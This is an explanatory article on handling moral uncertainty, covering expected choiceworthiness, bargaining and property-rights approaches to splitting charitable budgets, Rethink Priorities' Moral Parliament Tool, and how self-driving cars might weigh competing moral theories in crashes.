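Karnofsky also thought that a foundation should take an exceptional opportunity on one worldview when doing so means giving up only an ordinary one on another. In his example, a dollar spent on reforms for caged hens does as much good as 5 improved years of human life, and a dollar given to the usual human charities provides 0.002 such years. Then a treatment for a rare disease turns up that provides 2 per dollar, which is a thousand times as good as the usual human charities but less than half as good as the hen reforms. He saw a strong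 intuitive case for funding the treatment, although MEC would favor the reforms at that exchange rate between hen and human welfare.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its current account of the policy lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing them, and it accepts that dividing money among them according to their credibility will not maximize impact by any single standard.

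According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025 and still faces some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews. The letter adds that it has historically tried to equalize marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, so that an extra dollar does about the same amount of good wherever it goes. MEC would also recommend this. But equalizing returns across worldviews requires an exchange rate between them, so the organization seems to combine two approaches that make different assumptions about whether worldviews can be compared.

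### Why MEC puts everything in one place

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor called Jane who is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% to deworming, the gift scores 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d on the deworming theory and 500 − 4d on the soup-kitchen theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is

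0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Each extra percentage point for deworming adds 0.8, so MEC tells Jane to give deworming everything.

This assumes that the two theories' units count equally. If one unit on the soup-kitchen theory counts as r units on the deworming theory, each percentage point adds 2.4 − 1.6r, which is positive when r is below 1.5 and negative when it is above. Deworming therefore gets the whole fortune when r is 1.49, and the soup kitchens get it when r is 1.51. MEC allows a split only when r is exactly 1.5, in which case it allows any split.

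With diminishing returns, the split changes gradually instead of jumping. Suppose that each theory values only its own charity, and that good grows with the square root of the money, so four times the money does twice the good. If x is deworming's share of the budget, MEC now maximizes 0.6√x + 0.4r√(1 − x), and the best ratio of deworming money to soup-kitchen money is (1.5/r)². Raising the rate from 1.49 to 1.51 lowers deworming's share only from 50.3% to 49.7%. But normalizations can differ by much more than that, and at a rate of 15, deworming gets 1%.

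MEC gives deworming exactly 60% if the units count equally and returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard such a match between shares and credences as a coincidence. They think Jane should divide her money 60–40 because of her credences, whether or not returns diminish.

### How theories could bargain

The bargaining method of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt is one way to get that division without an exchange rate. It adapts economists' model of bargaining between people, treating each theory in which the agent has some credence as a party. The parties can agree on any available option or on a lottery over several. If they fail to agree, they get the disagreement point, the fallback against which they measure their gains, and no party accepts a deal that gives it less than that.

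Among the acceptable options, the parties settle on the Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. With two theories, it is the option A that maximizes

(CW₁(A) − d₁)^p × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^(1 − p)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the theories' scores at the disagreement point, and p is the credence in theory 1. Because credences are exponents, a theory with more credence has more bargaining power.

Suppose theory 1 values only charity A, at a units per dollar, and theory 2 values only charity B, at b units per dollar. Neither gets anything without an agreement. If a share x of each dollar goes to A, the product is

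(ax)^p × (b(1 − x))^(1 − p) = a^p × b^(1 − p) × x^p × (1 − x)^(1 − p)

The part containing a and b is the same for every split, so it cannot affect which split is best. The logarithm of the rest is p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and it peaks where its slope is zero:

p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), so x = p

If a donor has 60% credence in theory 1, charity A gets 60% of the money. Charity B would still get 40% even if it turned out to do a million times as much good as theory 2 had assumed. MEC with logarithmic returns maximizes the same expression when the units count equally. Here, though, the charities' returns are constant, and the logarithm comes from the bargaining rule.

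### What happens without an agreement?

The proportional result depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining between moral theories fails, and there is no fact about what that outcome would be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available score on each theory, the result of doing nothing, or a lottery in which each theory determines the choice with probability equal to its credence.

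Each of Jane's theories assigns some value to the other's charity, so the choice of fallback affects the split. If the fallback is the worst division of her money on each theory, deworming gets 60%. If it is giving nothing away, which scores 0 on both theories, deworming gets 65%. With that second fallback, deworming would get the whole fortune if her credence in the deworming theory were above about 83%.

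The fallback can also make an unwanted option decisive. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grantmaker has four proposals and is unsure whether animals count:

| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

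Suppose the credences are equal and the fallback is the worst score on each theory. Without the rat experiments, the worst score is 10 on the animal-inclusive theory and 0 on the other. Eradicating the disease then gains 5 on the first and 9 on the second, for a product of 45, while cash and leaflets both have a product of 0. Adding the rat experiments, which nobody would fund, lowers the worst score on the animal-inclusive theory to −50, and cash then wins with a product of 600 to eradication's 585.

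To prevent this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the fallback without counting any option that is worse than another on at least one theory and better on none. MEC can exclude the same options when measuring each theory's spread, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the two approaches roughly equal on this point.

Bargaining resists fanaticism better, since multiplying all of a theory's stakes gives it no more influence, but a theory with very low credence can still prevail. Suppose there are two options, and a theory with 1% credence favours the one that a theory with 99% credence opposes. Suppose also that, according to the majority theory, a breakdown in bargaining would lose more than 100 times as much value as accepting the option it opposes, while according to the minority theory, a breakdown would be no worse than accepting the other option. The bargain then settles entirely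 on the option the minority theory favours.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that the Nash solution captures why people want to divide their giving. When returns are constant, dividing the money 60–40 is no better or worse under this solution than tossing a coin with the same weights to decide which charity gets everything, because each theory's expected score is the same either way. They suspect that few donors who want to split their money would be just as happy with the coin toss.

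### One decision or a lifetime?

Another problem is how much to bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours giving the money to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving the money to homeless people.

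If she treats these as two separate "small-world" decisions, with the worst outcome on each theory as the fallback, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, and she may well kill someone. If she treats them as one "grand-world" decision, she can follow each theory on the issue that matters more to it. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's figures, letting two die and funding the work on extinction scores 9 on both theories. The best combination on either theory scores 10 on that theory and −10 on the other, so the Nash solution is the compromise.

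If every theory evaluates the two issues separately, MEC with a fixed exchange rate gives the same verdict whether the issues are decided together or one at a time. Narrow normalization does not, as shown by the case of the agent who accepted three harmful proposals one at a time. Bargaining over all of a lifetime's choices at once would remove the ambiguity about how to group decisions, but nobody can list all the options.

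In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC. In the paper published in 2024, they leave open which is better.

### Giving each theory its own money

Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) is more favourable to bargaining. He imagines a representative for each theory and gives each one a share of the agent's money and time equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives can trade, but if no trade is worth making, each spends its share as it likes.

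In Plant's main example, someone has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, on which preventing human extinction is hundreds of times as cost-effective as reducing poverty, and 40% in a person-affecting view that favours helping the poor. Plant says that MEC would give all the money to preventing extinction even if the credence in total utilitarianism were only 1%. In this example, his method gives it 60%.

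The method also limits how much morality can demand. In the earlier comparison with the drowning child, a 10% credence in Singer's view was enough to make giving right under MEC. Under Plant's approach, Singer's view is allocated only 10% of the person's resources, so she gives away roughly a tenth, plus whatever her other views recommend.

Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, shows why ownership matters. Suppose a theory with 60% credence values global health spending by the square root of its share of the budget, while a theory with 40% credence values spending on future generations in direct proportion to its share. Suppose also that the fallback is a lottery for control of the whole budget, with odds equal to the credences. On the health theory, a 60% chance of the whole budget is worth the same as a certain 36%, since √0.36 = 0.6. Any certain share above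 36% is therefore better on that theory than the lottery, and the Nash solution gives global health about half the budget. If the fallback is instead each theory's worst outcome, global health gets only 43%.

If each theory starts with its own share of the budget, the fallback is the 60–40 division. Any other division of the money between these two causes leaves one theory worse off, so neither theory can reduce the other's share, regardless of how returns change with spending.

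Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this idea into the Moral Marketplace Theory, which starts from proportional shares and departs from them only when the change is better according to every theory. In their example, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours a contraception charity. If each theory's representative spends half the money on its favourite charity, the effects cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues score this outcome at 0 on both theories, and spending everything on malaria nets at 3 on both, so the representatives agree to buy nets. MEC also recommends nets if the theories' units count equally. But if a unit on either theory counts as more than about 1.86 units on the other, MEC recommends giving everything to that theory's favourite charity.

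The case for proportional giving rests partly on the doubts about exchange rates and partly on intuition. Kaczmarek and colleagues think that a morally uncertain person should look for the best compromise between theories, as people with different values do, rather than the best gamble. Lloyd considers the worry that the wish to divide money is just a bias. Savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money in bonds, and four-fifths in stocks when the numbers are reversed. He replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty holds up much better on reflection than any such intuition about investments, but that won't persuade a donor who doesn't share it.

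Ownership also helps less when a choice cannot be divided. Suppose someone has 10% credence that he should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% that he should not. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence, so he would have a 10% chance of pushing the man. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. With two options and no deal to make, this is a majority vote, and the stakes once again make no difference.

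### Can splitting be worse on every theory?

When returns are constant and an exchange rate exists, splitting the money never beats giving it all to the better of the two options. In Jane's original case, with equal units, a 60–40 split scores 308, while giving everything to deworming scores 340. A defender of proportional giving can reply that this comparison assumes an exchange rate, and that no other division of Jane's money is better on both theories.

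The reply fails when there are several budgets. Suppose a foundation has $10 million this year and $10 million next year, and equal credence in two theories, one of which values only charity A and the other only charity B. Charity A does 10 units of good per million dollars this year and 1 next year, while charity B does 1 this year and 10 next year. Splitting each budget equally produces 55 units on each theory. Giving this year's budget to A and next year's to B produces 100 on each. Splitting every budget therefore does worse on both theories, whatever the exchange rate between their units. This is worse than failing to maximize impact by any single standard.

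Trade solves the problem if the theories can bargain over both years together. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on the killing and the donation together, so she should let two people die and fund the work on extinction. This rule is less arbitrary than picking a time span. It also means two foundations with the same credences and opportunities could get different verdicts because one can plan further ahead.

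### Who decides the starting shares?

A critic can also ask why 60% credence should entitle a theory to 60% of the money. In the Nash model, that division followed from other assumptions, but the property rights approach assumes it from the start. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend this assumption by its results and by analogy with markets, where people trade what they already own, but the analogy doesn't explain why people should own what they start with.

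It is also unclear whether a donor should split her own budget between worldviews or aim for that split across all philanthropy. Open Philanthropy raised the possibility that 99% of the world's philanthropy already follows one of two equally appealing worldviews. In that case, a donor who splits her own budget would give half to each, but one who wants all philanthropy to reflect her credences should give everything to the neglected worldview.

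Equal shares would also depend on how one counts worldviews. Combining the long-termist and near-termist views with the human-centred and animal-inclusive ones gives four worldviews, two of them long-termist. Karnofsky treated those two as nearly the same because they recommend similar grants. Under equal shares, merging them would cut long-termism's share from a half to a third. Shares based on credence avoid this, since the merged worldview has the combined credence of the two.

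Wei Dai described a puzzle about such trades in a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose someone with credence in both total utilitarianism and egoism once thought that the universe might support either a vast amount of life and computation or an unimaginably larger amount. The utilitarian representative would have traded away its influence in the smaller universe for more influence in the larger one, where much more would be at stake in its view. The egoist representative would have gladly accepted. If the universe then turns out to be the smaller one, the deal requires this person to ignore the far future, even though that future is still vast and her credence in total utilitarianism hasn't changed.

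One reply is that this deal binds nobody, because nobody actually made it. If an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now, she can no longer bargain over what she has since learned. But Karnofsky's 2018 framework included "fairness agreements", which honour hypothetical deals between worldviews, based on less information than we have now. He expected these to favour long-termism, because opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks had turned out better than one might have guessed. A foundation that enforces such agreements needs a reason to set the imagined bargain before anyone had studied catastrophic risks but after astronomers had measured the universe.

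## What happens when one set of credences is run through several methods?

A donor who has settled her credences must still choose a comparison method. In 2024, the research organization Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, which shows how much this choice affects the division of a budget. Users set their credences in several worldviews, pick some charitable projects and choose a method, and the tool calculates how to divide the budget. They can then change the method while keeping everything else the same.

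The tool builds on Newberry and Ord's parliament analogy. Each worldview has delegates in proportion to its credence, so someone evenly split between Kantianism and common-sense morality might have ten delegates for each. The delegates can also represent members of a group who disagree.

### From worldviews to scores

A worldview in the tool is mostly a list of importance scores from 0 to 1. The scores cover which species matter, whether future people matter as much as present ones, whether creating good things matters as much as preventing bad ones, and how much pleasure, flourishing and justice each contribute to value. A worldview also includes an attitude to risk. The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to animals, gives weight to justice but not to pleasure or pain, and is highly risk-averse.

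Each of the 19 hypothetical projects has a profile of who and what it benefits, such as 90% humans and 10% birds and mammals. Each also has a scale, which is the amount of good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects counted fully. Its risk profile gives the chances that it achieves nothing, does far better than expected or backfires.

To score a project on a worldview, the tool multiplies each share of the benefits by its importance and adds up the results within each category. It then multiplies the category totals together and multiplies the result by the scale:

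CW = scale × Π (Σ importance × share)

The sum is over the items within each category, and the product is over the categories. Suppose a project has a scale of 1,000, gives 90% of its benefits to humans and 10% to animals, and splits them equally between the present and the future. A worldview that scores humans at 1, animals at 0, the present at 1, the future at 0.5 and everything else at 1 assigns the project a value of 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 675, before any adjustment for risk.

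MEC requires these scores to share a unit, and the 0-to-1 importance scores supply one. A project gets the same score under any two worldviews that fully value everything it does and have the same attitude to risk. This builds an exchange rate between worldviews into the tool, so users never have to enter one.

### A parliament of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology (duty-based ethics). A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism.

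The developers therefore gave two-thirds of the seats to utilitarian worldviews, a quarter of them negative utilitarian. The largest blocs went to two views that value present and future individuals equally but differ on how much value human flourishing adds to pleasure. The remaining third went to worldviews further from standard utilitarianism, including a large egalitarian bloc to represent people who focus on animals.

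This parliament considered nine projects. Three were in global health and development (tuberculosis treatment, cash transfers and just treatment of humans), three in animal welfare (legal work for chickens, shrimp welfare and happier farm animals), and three in global catastrophic risk (pandemics, AI and public awareness of existential threats).

| Method | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Global catastrophic risk |
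| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mixture with broad appeal, but little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace | A wide spread across causes |
| Nash bargaining | Almost the same spread as the marketplace |

My Favourite Theory follows the largest bloc, which favours large projects even if most of the beneficiaries don't exist yet. MEC favours shrimp welfare and AI because each has enormous stakes on some worldviews. Under ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest project and transfers its votes, shrimp welfare wins because many worldviews rank it highly.

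Some of these differences follow from how the methods work. Ranked-choice voting always gives one project all the money. The moral marketplace gives each worldview its own share of the budget, so it diversifies whenever worldviews favour different projects. Nash bargaining in the tool starts from the same shares. The developers assumed diminishing returns, which also encourage diversification, but they report the same general patterns without that assumption.

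Davis (2025), the organization's chief executive, tried other credences in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*. He divided credence equally among the tool's worldviews in one version and among only the consequentialist ones in another. He found that, under the same moral and factual assumptions, changing the method could send at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it, to any of the three causes.

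Davis also gave a consequentialist parliament a tenth project to consider, which aimed to reduce the worst pest-control practices. Adding it changed the Borda rule's recommendation substantially but the other methods' results only slightly. The independence requirement is meant to rule out this weakness, although it concerns options nobody would choose, and some delegates might well want to fund better pest control.

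Under approval voting, a delegate approves an allocation if it comes close enough to the best one on her worldview, but Davis points out that there is no natural threshold for "close enough". Two people who use approval voting with the same credences could therefore get different recommendations if they set different thresholds.

### Multiplying one project's scale by ten

The awareness project, called the Cassandra Fund in the tool, tries to alert the public to existential threats so that governments will pass safety laws. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of the shrimp project. But it did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview.

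Rethink Priorities then multiplied the fund's scale by ten. Many more worldviews strongly favoured it, and so did MEC and Nash bargaining, but approval voting still did not. On a person-affecting view, the value of the distant future makes no difference, so the larger scale gave that view's delegates no new reason to approve.

Nash bargaining responded because the developers multiplied the scale of a single project, the fund. Multiplying all of a theory's stakes would have given that theory no more bargaining power. Scaling up only the fund made it more attractive compared with the other projects on many worldviews, so those worldviews' delegates had reason to spend their own shares on it.

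The tenfold increase is a change in the assumed facts rather than a reversal caused by the method. It matters because those facts are so uncertain. The fund's scale depends on how long humanity would survive, how good people's lives would be, and how much credit one project deserves for a future that many people helped to protect, and estimates of each can easily differ by more than a factor of ten.

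### Five COVID projects and three versions of MEC

Researchers later used the same software to build parliaments for other decisions. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues imagine a local government that can spend a COVID-19 grant on air filters in schools, enforcement of mask mandates, antiviral drugs for severe cases, research on a better vaccine, or outreach to persuade more people to take existing vaccines. Six worldviews have equal representation, and all five projects have the same scale.

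When returns are constant, MEC gives everything to vaccine research. The Borda rule chooses outreach, and approval voting divides the money between these two projects, although only half of the delegates approve. The moral marketplace funds a wider range of projects but gives nothing to mask enforcement. Maximin, which makes the least satisfied worldview as satisfied as possible, divides the money almost evenly. My Favourite Theory gives no answer because no single worldview has the most delegates.

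Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* reports that, with diminishing returns, MEC gives only a slight majority of the money to the two vaccine projects, and maximin leans towards antivirals. The Borda rule and ranked-choice voting both choose outreach.

Clatterbuck and colleagues publish every importance score and every project profile, so one can also test how MEC's verdict depends on normalization. Multiplying out their figures gives these scores:

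| Worldview and its priority | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach | Antivirals | Gap between best and worst project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: total well-being | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Social Engineer: health of future societies | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Rule of Rescue: people in immediate danger | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Capabilities: freedom and resources to flourish | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
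| Libertarian: autonomy | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Redress: making up for past injustice | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 | |

These figures reproduce the paper's results for MEC and the Borda rule, but not its nearly even split under maximin. Vaccine research wins narrowly under MEC, mainly because the Social Engineer strongly prefers it to outreach.

The gap between the best and worst project is almost nine times as large for the Utilitarian as for Redress. Redress prioritizes the worst off, so it gives most people low importance scores, and multiplying by those scores shrinks every gap. Its small gap therefore doesn't mean that it is nearly indifferent between the projects. If we normalize by range so that all six worldviews have the same gap, outreach wins with an average of 0.59 to research's 0.44. Outreach also wins under variance normalization.

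Another convention gives a third answer. All six worldviews score benefits to the worst-off 1% of people at 1, so the tool in effect treats helping these people as equally important on every worldview. Suppose we instead treat benefits spread evenly over the whole population as equally important on every worldview. The Rule of Rescue gives such benefits 0.136 of full weight, so all its scores rise by a factor of about 7.4. Redress's scores rise by a factor of 3.8 and those of Capabilities by 1.9, while the other three worldviews' scores stay the same. Antivirals now win with an average of 0.52, against 0.28 for research.

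Under each worldview, the ranking of the projects and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. The choice of unit alone determines whether MEC favors funding research, outreach or antivirals.

### Choosing a unit for charities

The same problem arises with real charities. Rethink Priorities built a parliament around the moral weights of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. GiveWell values preventing the death of a child aged five to nine as much as doubling one person's consumption for 134 years. In the parliament, preventing that death scores 1, so doubling one person's consumption for a year scores 1/134, or about 0.0075.

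The developers created an income-focused worldview by multiplying the weight on extra consumption by ten. They could have expressed the same priorities by dividing the weights on death and disability by ten instead. The last column below shows the scores that would result.

| Project | GiveWell's weights | Income-focused | Income-focused, divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heifer International (farm animals for poor families) | 826 | 8,183 | 818 |
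| MiracleFeet (treatment for clubfoot) | 1,299 | 3,633 | 363 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs for children | 1,106 | 3,050 | 305 |
| Contraception | 454 | 1,086 | 109 |

Suppose a donor has equal credence in GiveWell's weights and the income-focused worldview, and returns are constant. Heifer International beats MiracleFeet by about 4,505 to 2,466 with the developers' figures, but MiracleFeet wins by 831 to 822 if the income-focused scores are divided by ten. This is the same two-envelopes problem as in the example of a person and a chicken, here applied to a child's life and a family's income.

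Rethink Priorities' reported allocations assume diminishing returns. When every delegate uses GiveWell's weights, MEC gives Heifer International about 18% of the money. Under a worldview that also counts the suffering of farmed animals, its score falls from 826 to 366. If half the delegates hold that worldview, the charity gets less under MEC and even less under maximin.

### How much can invented projects show?

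These tests show that the choice of method can change an allocation completely, but they don't show how often that happens to real donors. Rethink Priorities designed the original projects to highlight differences between worldviews, which probably makes disagreement between methods more common than it would be in a random list of charities. The developers also found it hard to agree on the inputs, even though they built the tool mainly for teaching.

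The tool's default scales were chosen partly because they produced intuitive rankings of the projects on each worldview. That is a reasonable way to choose scales for the Borda rule, which uses only the rankings, but MEC also depends on the sizes of the gaps between projects, and very different gaps can produce the same ranking. Someone who finds all of the tool's rankings sensible therefore has little reason yet to trust its MEC allocation.

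The survey is also weak evidence about moral uncertainty because it asked people which moral view they identified with most. Someone with 51% credence in utilitarianism would give the same answer as someone with 99%. The egalitarian bloc reflects the developers' judgement about how to represent animal advocates.

Deontology fits the tool poorly. Deontologists often care about which acts are permissible rather than how much good an act does, and an absolute ban on violating rights isn't equivalent to a large deduction from a project's score. Clatterbuck and colleagues think existing work on deontological decision theory could help. For now, the tool models a Kantian as someone who scores charitable projects by unusual values, and its results have little bearing on dilemmas such as whether to lie to a murderer.

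Capping importance scores at 1 also excludes a kind of theory that causes trouble for MEC. Davis describes someone with 10% credence in contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and 0.1% credence in a version that multiplies all its stakes by 100,000. Under MEC, the amplified version has 1,000 times as much influence as the ordinary one. The cap prevents this, but it is only a scoring convention and gives no reason to think the amplified theory is false.

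The developers conclude that, given the worldviews popular among effective altruists, key factual uncertainties matter at least as much as moral ones. They could make an arts charity the top choice on almost every worldview by raising its scale far enough. This is unsurprising in a parliament where most delegates want to do as much good as possible, since the amount of good a project does will often determine their choice. The conclusion may not hold for a parliament whose members disagree about whether consequences are what matter.

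Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* is more cautious. It sets up four worldviews about how effective altruism should grow, such as by recruiting a mass membership or a small elite devoted to AI safety. It also sets up five projects, including campus groups and an advertising campaign. The developers gave the projects similar scales because they lacked reliable data. They call this assumption unrealistic, warn that the results are sensitive to it, and don't endorse the model's conclusions.

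Rethink Priorities has since moved from hypothetical budgets to real donations. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* (May 2026) describes a fund that divides donors' money among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Its model treats how to combine ethical views as one of the uncertainties that affect where the money should go.

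## How should a self-driving car act when moral theories disagree about a crash?

In an emergency, an automated car follows a policy that its designers chose beforehand, whereas a human driver reacts. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argued that automated cars will almost certainly crash occasionally, even if their sensors and algorithms work perfectly. These cars can also predict several possible crashes and steer towards one of them, so some of their choices will have a moral component.

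Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim addressed the designers' problem in "Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty", a chapter in a 2017 Oxford University Press book. They proposed programming vehicles by expected moral value, another name for MEC, rather than defending one moral theory.

A case in Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) shows how much can depend on the exchange rate. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd of pedestrians. If the self-driving car brakes, he will hit and kill them. If it accelerates into him, he will die but the pedestrians will be unharmed. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, even though more people would die, because killing someone seems worse than letting people die.

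Suppose there are five pedestrians, and the designers have 60% credence in a theory that counts only deaths. They have 40% credence in a duty-based theory on which killing one person is as bad as allowing 20 to die. The first theory favours hitting the motorcyclist by 5 − 1 = 4 units, and the second favours braking by 20 − 5 = 15.

| What counts equally on both theories | Case for hitting him | Case for braking | MEC recommends |
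|---|---|---|---|
| A death the car allows | 2.4 | 6 | Braking |
| A death the car causes | 2.4 | 0.3 | Hitting him |

The verdict flips when one unit on the duty-based theory counts as 0.4 of a unit on the death-counting theory. At that rate, killing the motorcyclist is as bad on the duty-based theory as eight deaths are on the death-counting theory. Switching between the table's two ways of matching units changes the recommendation for any credence in the death-counting theory from about 16% to 79%. Range and variance normalization within the decision would both recommend hitting the motorcyclist, because with two options they choose the one favored by the majority of credence.

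### Three manoeuvres and degrees of injury

In a real crash, a car has more than two possible manoeuvres, and most injuries aren't fatal. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for such cases called Ethical Valence Theory. Every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and the worse the injury would be, the stronger the claim. Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how strongly society wants the car to protect that kind of person. A moral profile then determines how the car balances its passengers' claims against everyone else's.

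Evans and colleagues compare two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless its own passengers face severe injury. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless someone with a higher valence faces severe injury. In their example, the car can hit a young pedestrian, a wall or another car head-on, and the pedestrian has the highest valence.

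| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 metres per second | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every crash is severe, which triggers each profile's exception for severe injury. The altruistic car therefore protects its passengers instead of putting the pedestrian first, and the egoistic car does the opposite. A frontal impact counts as severe for a car's occupants above 7.78 metres per second, so a slight difference in speed near that threshold can decide who gets hurt.

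Ethical Valence Theory needs no exchange rate between moral theories because the designers choose one profile and the car follows it. Evans and colleagues leave open which profile is right, and designers who are unsure still need a comparison method, so the theory postpones the problem of moral uncertainty.

The valences are also controversial because the example ranks people partly by age, following surveys in which Western respondents preferred to spare the young. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Evans and colleagues suggest that a ranking by type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian, might still be acceptable.

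Their harm figures can also be used to test normalization. They measure a crash's harm to a road user by multiplying the change in speed by a factor for physical vulnerability, then average over the chance that the car misses its intended path. In the table below, the columns for others give the combined harm to the pedestrian and the other car.

| Manoeuvre | Passengers, 15 m/s | Others, 15 m/s | Passengers, 7.5 m/s | Others, 7.5 m/s |
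|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the other car | 7.02 | 16.69 | 4.08 | 10.32 |
| Hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 14.25 | 1.12 | 5.59 |
| Hit the wall | 12.64 | 1.57 | 4.86 | 0.56 |

Suppose the designers split their credence between a view on which only harm to passengers matters and a view on which only harm to others matters. Hitting the other car is worse than hitting the pedestrian on both views, so the choice is between the pedestrian and the wall. The next table shows, for each method, the credence in the passenger view above which it recommends hitting the pedestrian.

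| Method | 15 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| MEC with the harm units counted equally | 55% | 57% |
| Range or variance, without the head-on crash | 50% | 50% |
| Range, with all three manoeuvres | 46% | 34% |
| Variance, with all three manoeuvres | 44% | 35% |

Like arson in the earlier example, the head-on crash matters even though neither view would choose it. It is the worst outcome for others but falls in the middle for passengers, so including it reduces the influence of the view that protects others.

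This effect is stronger at the lower speed because a head-on crash is still bad when the other car is moving fast. With 40% credence in the passenger view, the faster car should hit the wall and the slower car should hit the pedestrian under range normalization. If the units are counted equally, the car should hit the wall at both speeds under MEC.

A car's planning software may generate many possible paths, including reckless ones. Under a narrow method, engineers could therefore change whom the car protects by adding paths it would never take.

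### Credences from the Moral Machine

Designers also need credences, which they could draw from public opinion. The Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, showed people dilemmas in which an automated car's brakes fail just before a crossing. The car can stay on course or swerve, and someone dies either way. About 1.3 million people from 233 countries and territories responded.

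Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used the answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas in a single session and had not taken part again. They formalized six principles:

| Principle | What it tells the car to do |
|---|---|
| Sentient utilitarianism | Save the most lives, including animals' |
| Classical utilitarianism | Save the most human lives |
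| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Save the most remaining years of human life |
| Agent-centred deontology | Sacrifice its passengers rather than involve pedestrians |
| Patient-centred deontology | Do the same, but avoid swerving if that is impossible |
| Contractarian deontology | Save pedestrians who are crossing legally |

For each respondent, they calculated the percentage of choices that clearly fitted each principle and used these percentages as a guide to the person's credences. They averaged the percentages over all respondents and gave each principle a proportional share of the 100 delegates in a parliament. They also built a separate parliament for each respondent.

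The parliaments decided each dilemma by majority vote, by the Borda rule and by My Favourite Theory. For each decision, Kuilman and colleagues counted how many of the six principles it respected and how many it violated; the rest were ambiguous. If everyone in danger is crossing illegally, for example, contractarian deontology favours neither option. The Borda rule let delegates give both options 0 points in such cases, which Kuilman and colleagues expected to produce fewer violations.

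The Borda rule appeared to do well on average, but the researchers declined to name a best method. The standard deviation was about one principle for every method, which is large on a scale from zero to six, but it mostly reflects differences among the dilemmas. With roughly 50,000 responses, the standard error of an average is only about 0.004, so even a small difference between methods could be statistically significant.

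Their main reason was that a significant difference would still mean little, because the results depend on how they formalized the principles. They left out virtue ethics because they could not formalize it well, and their dilemmas did not include the chance that someone might survive.

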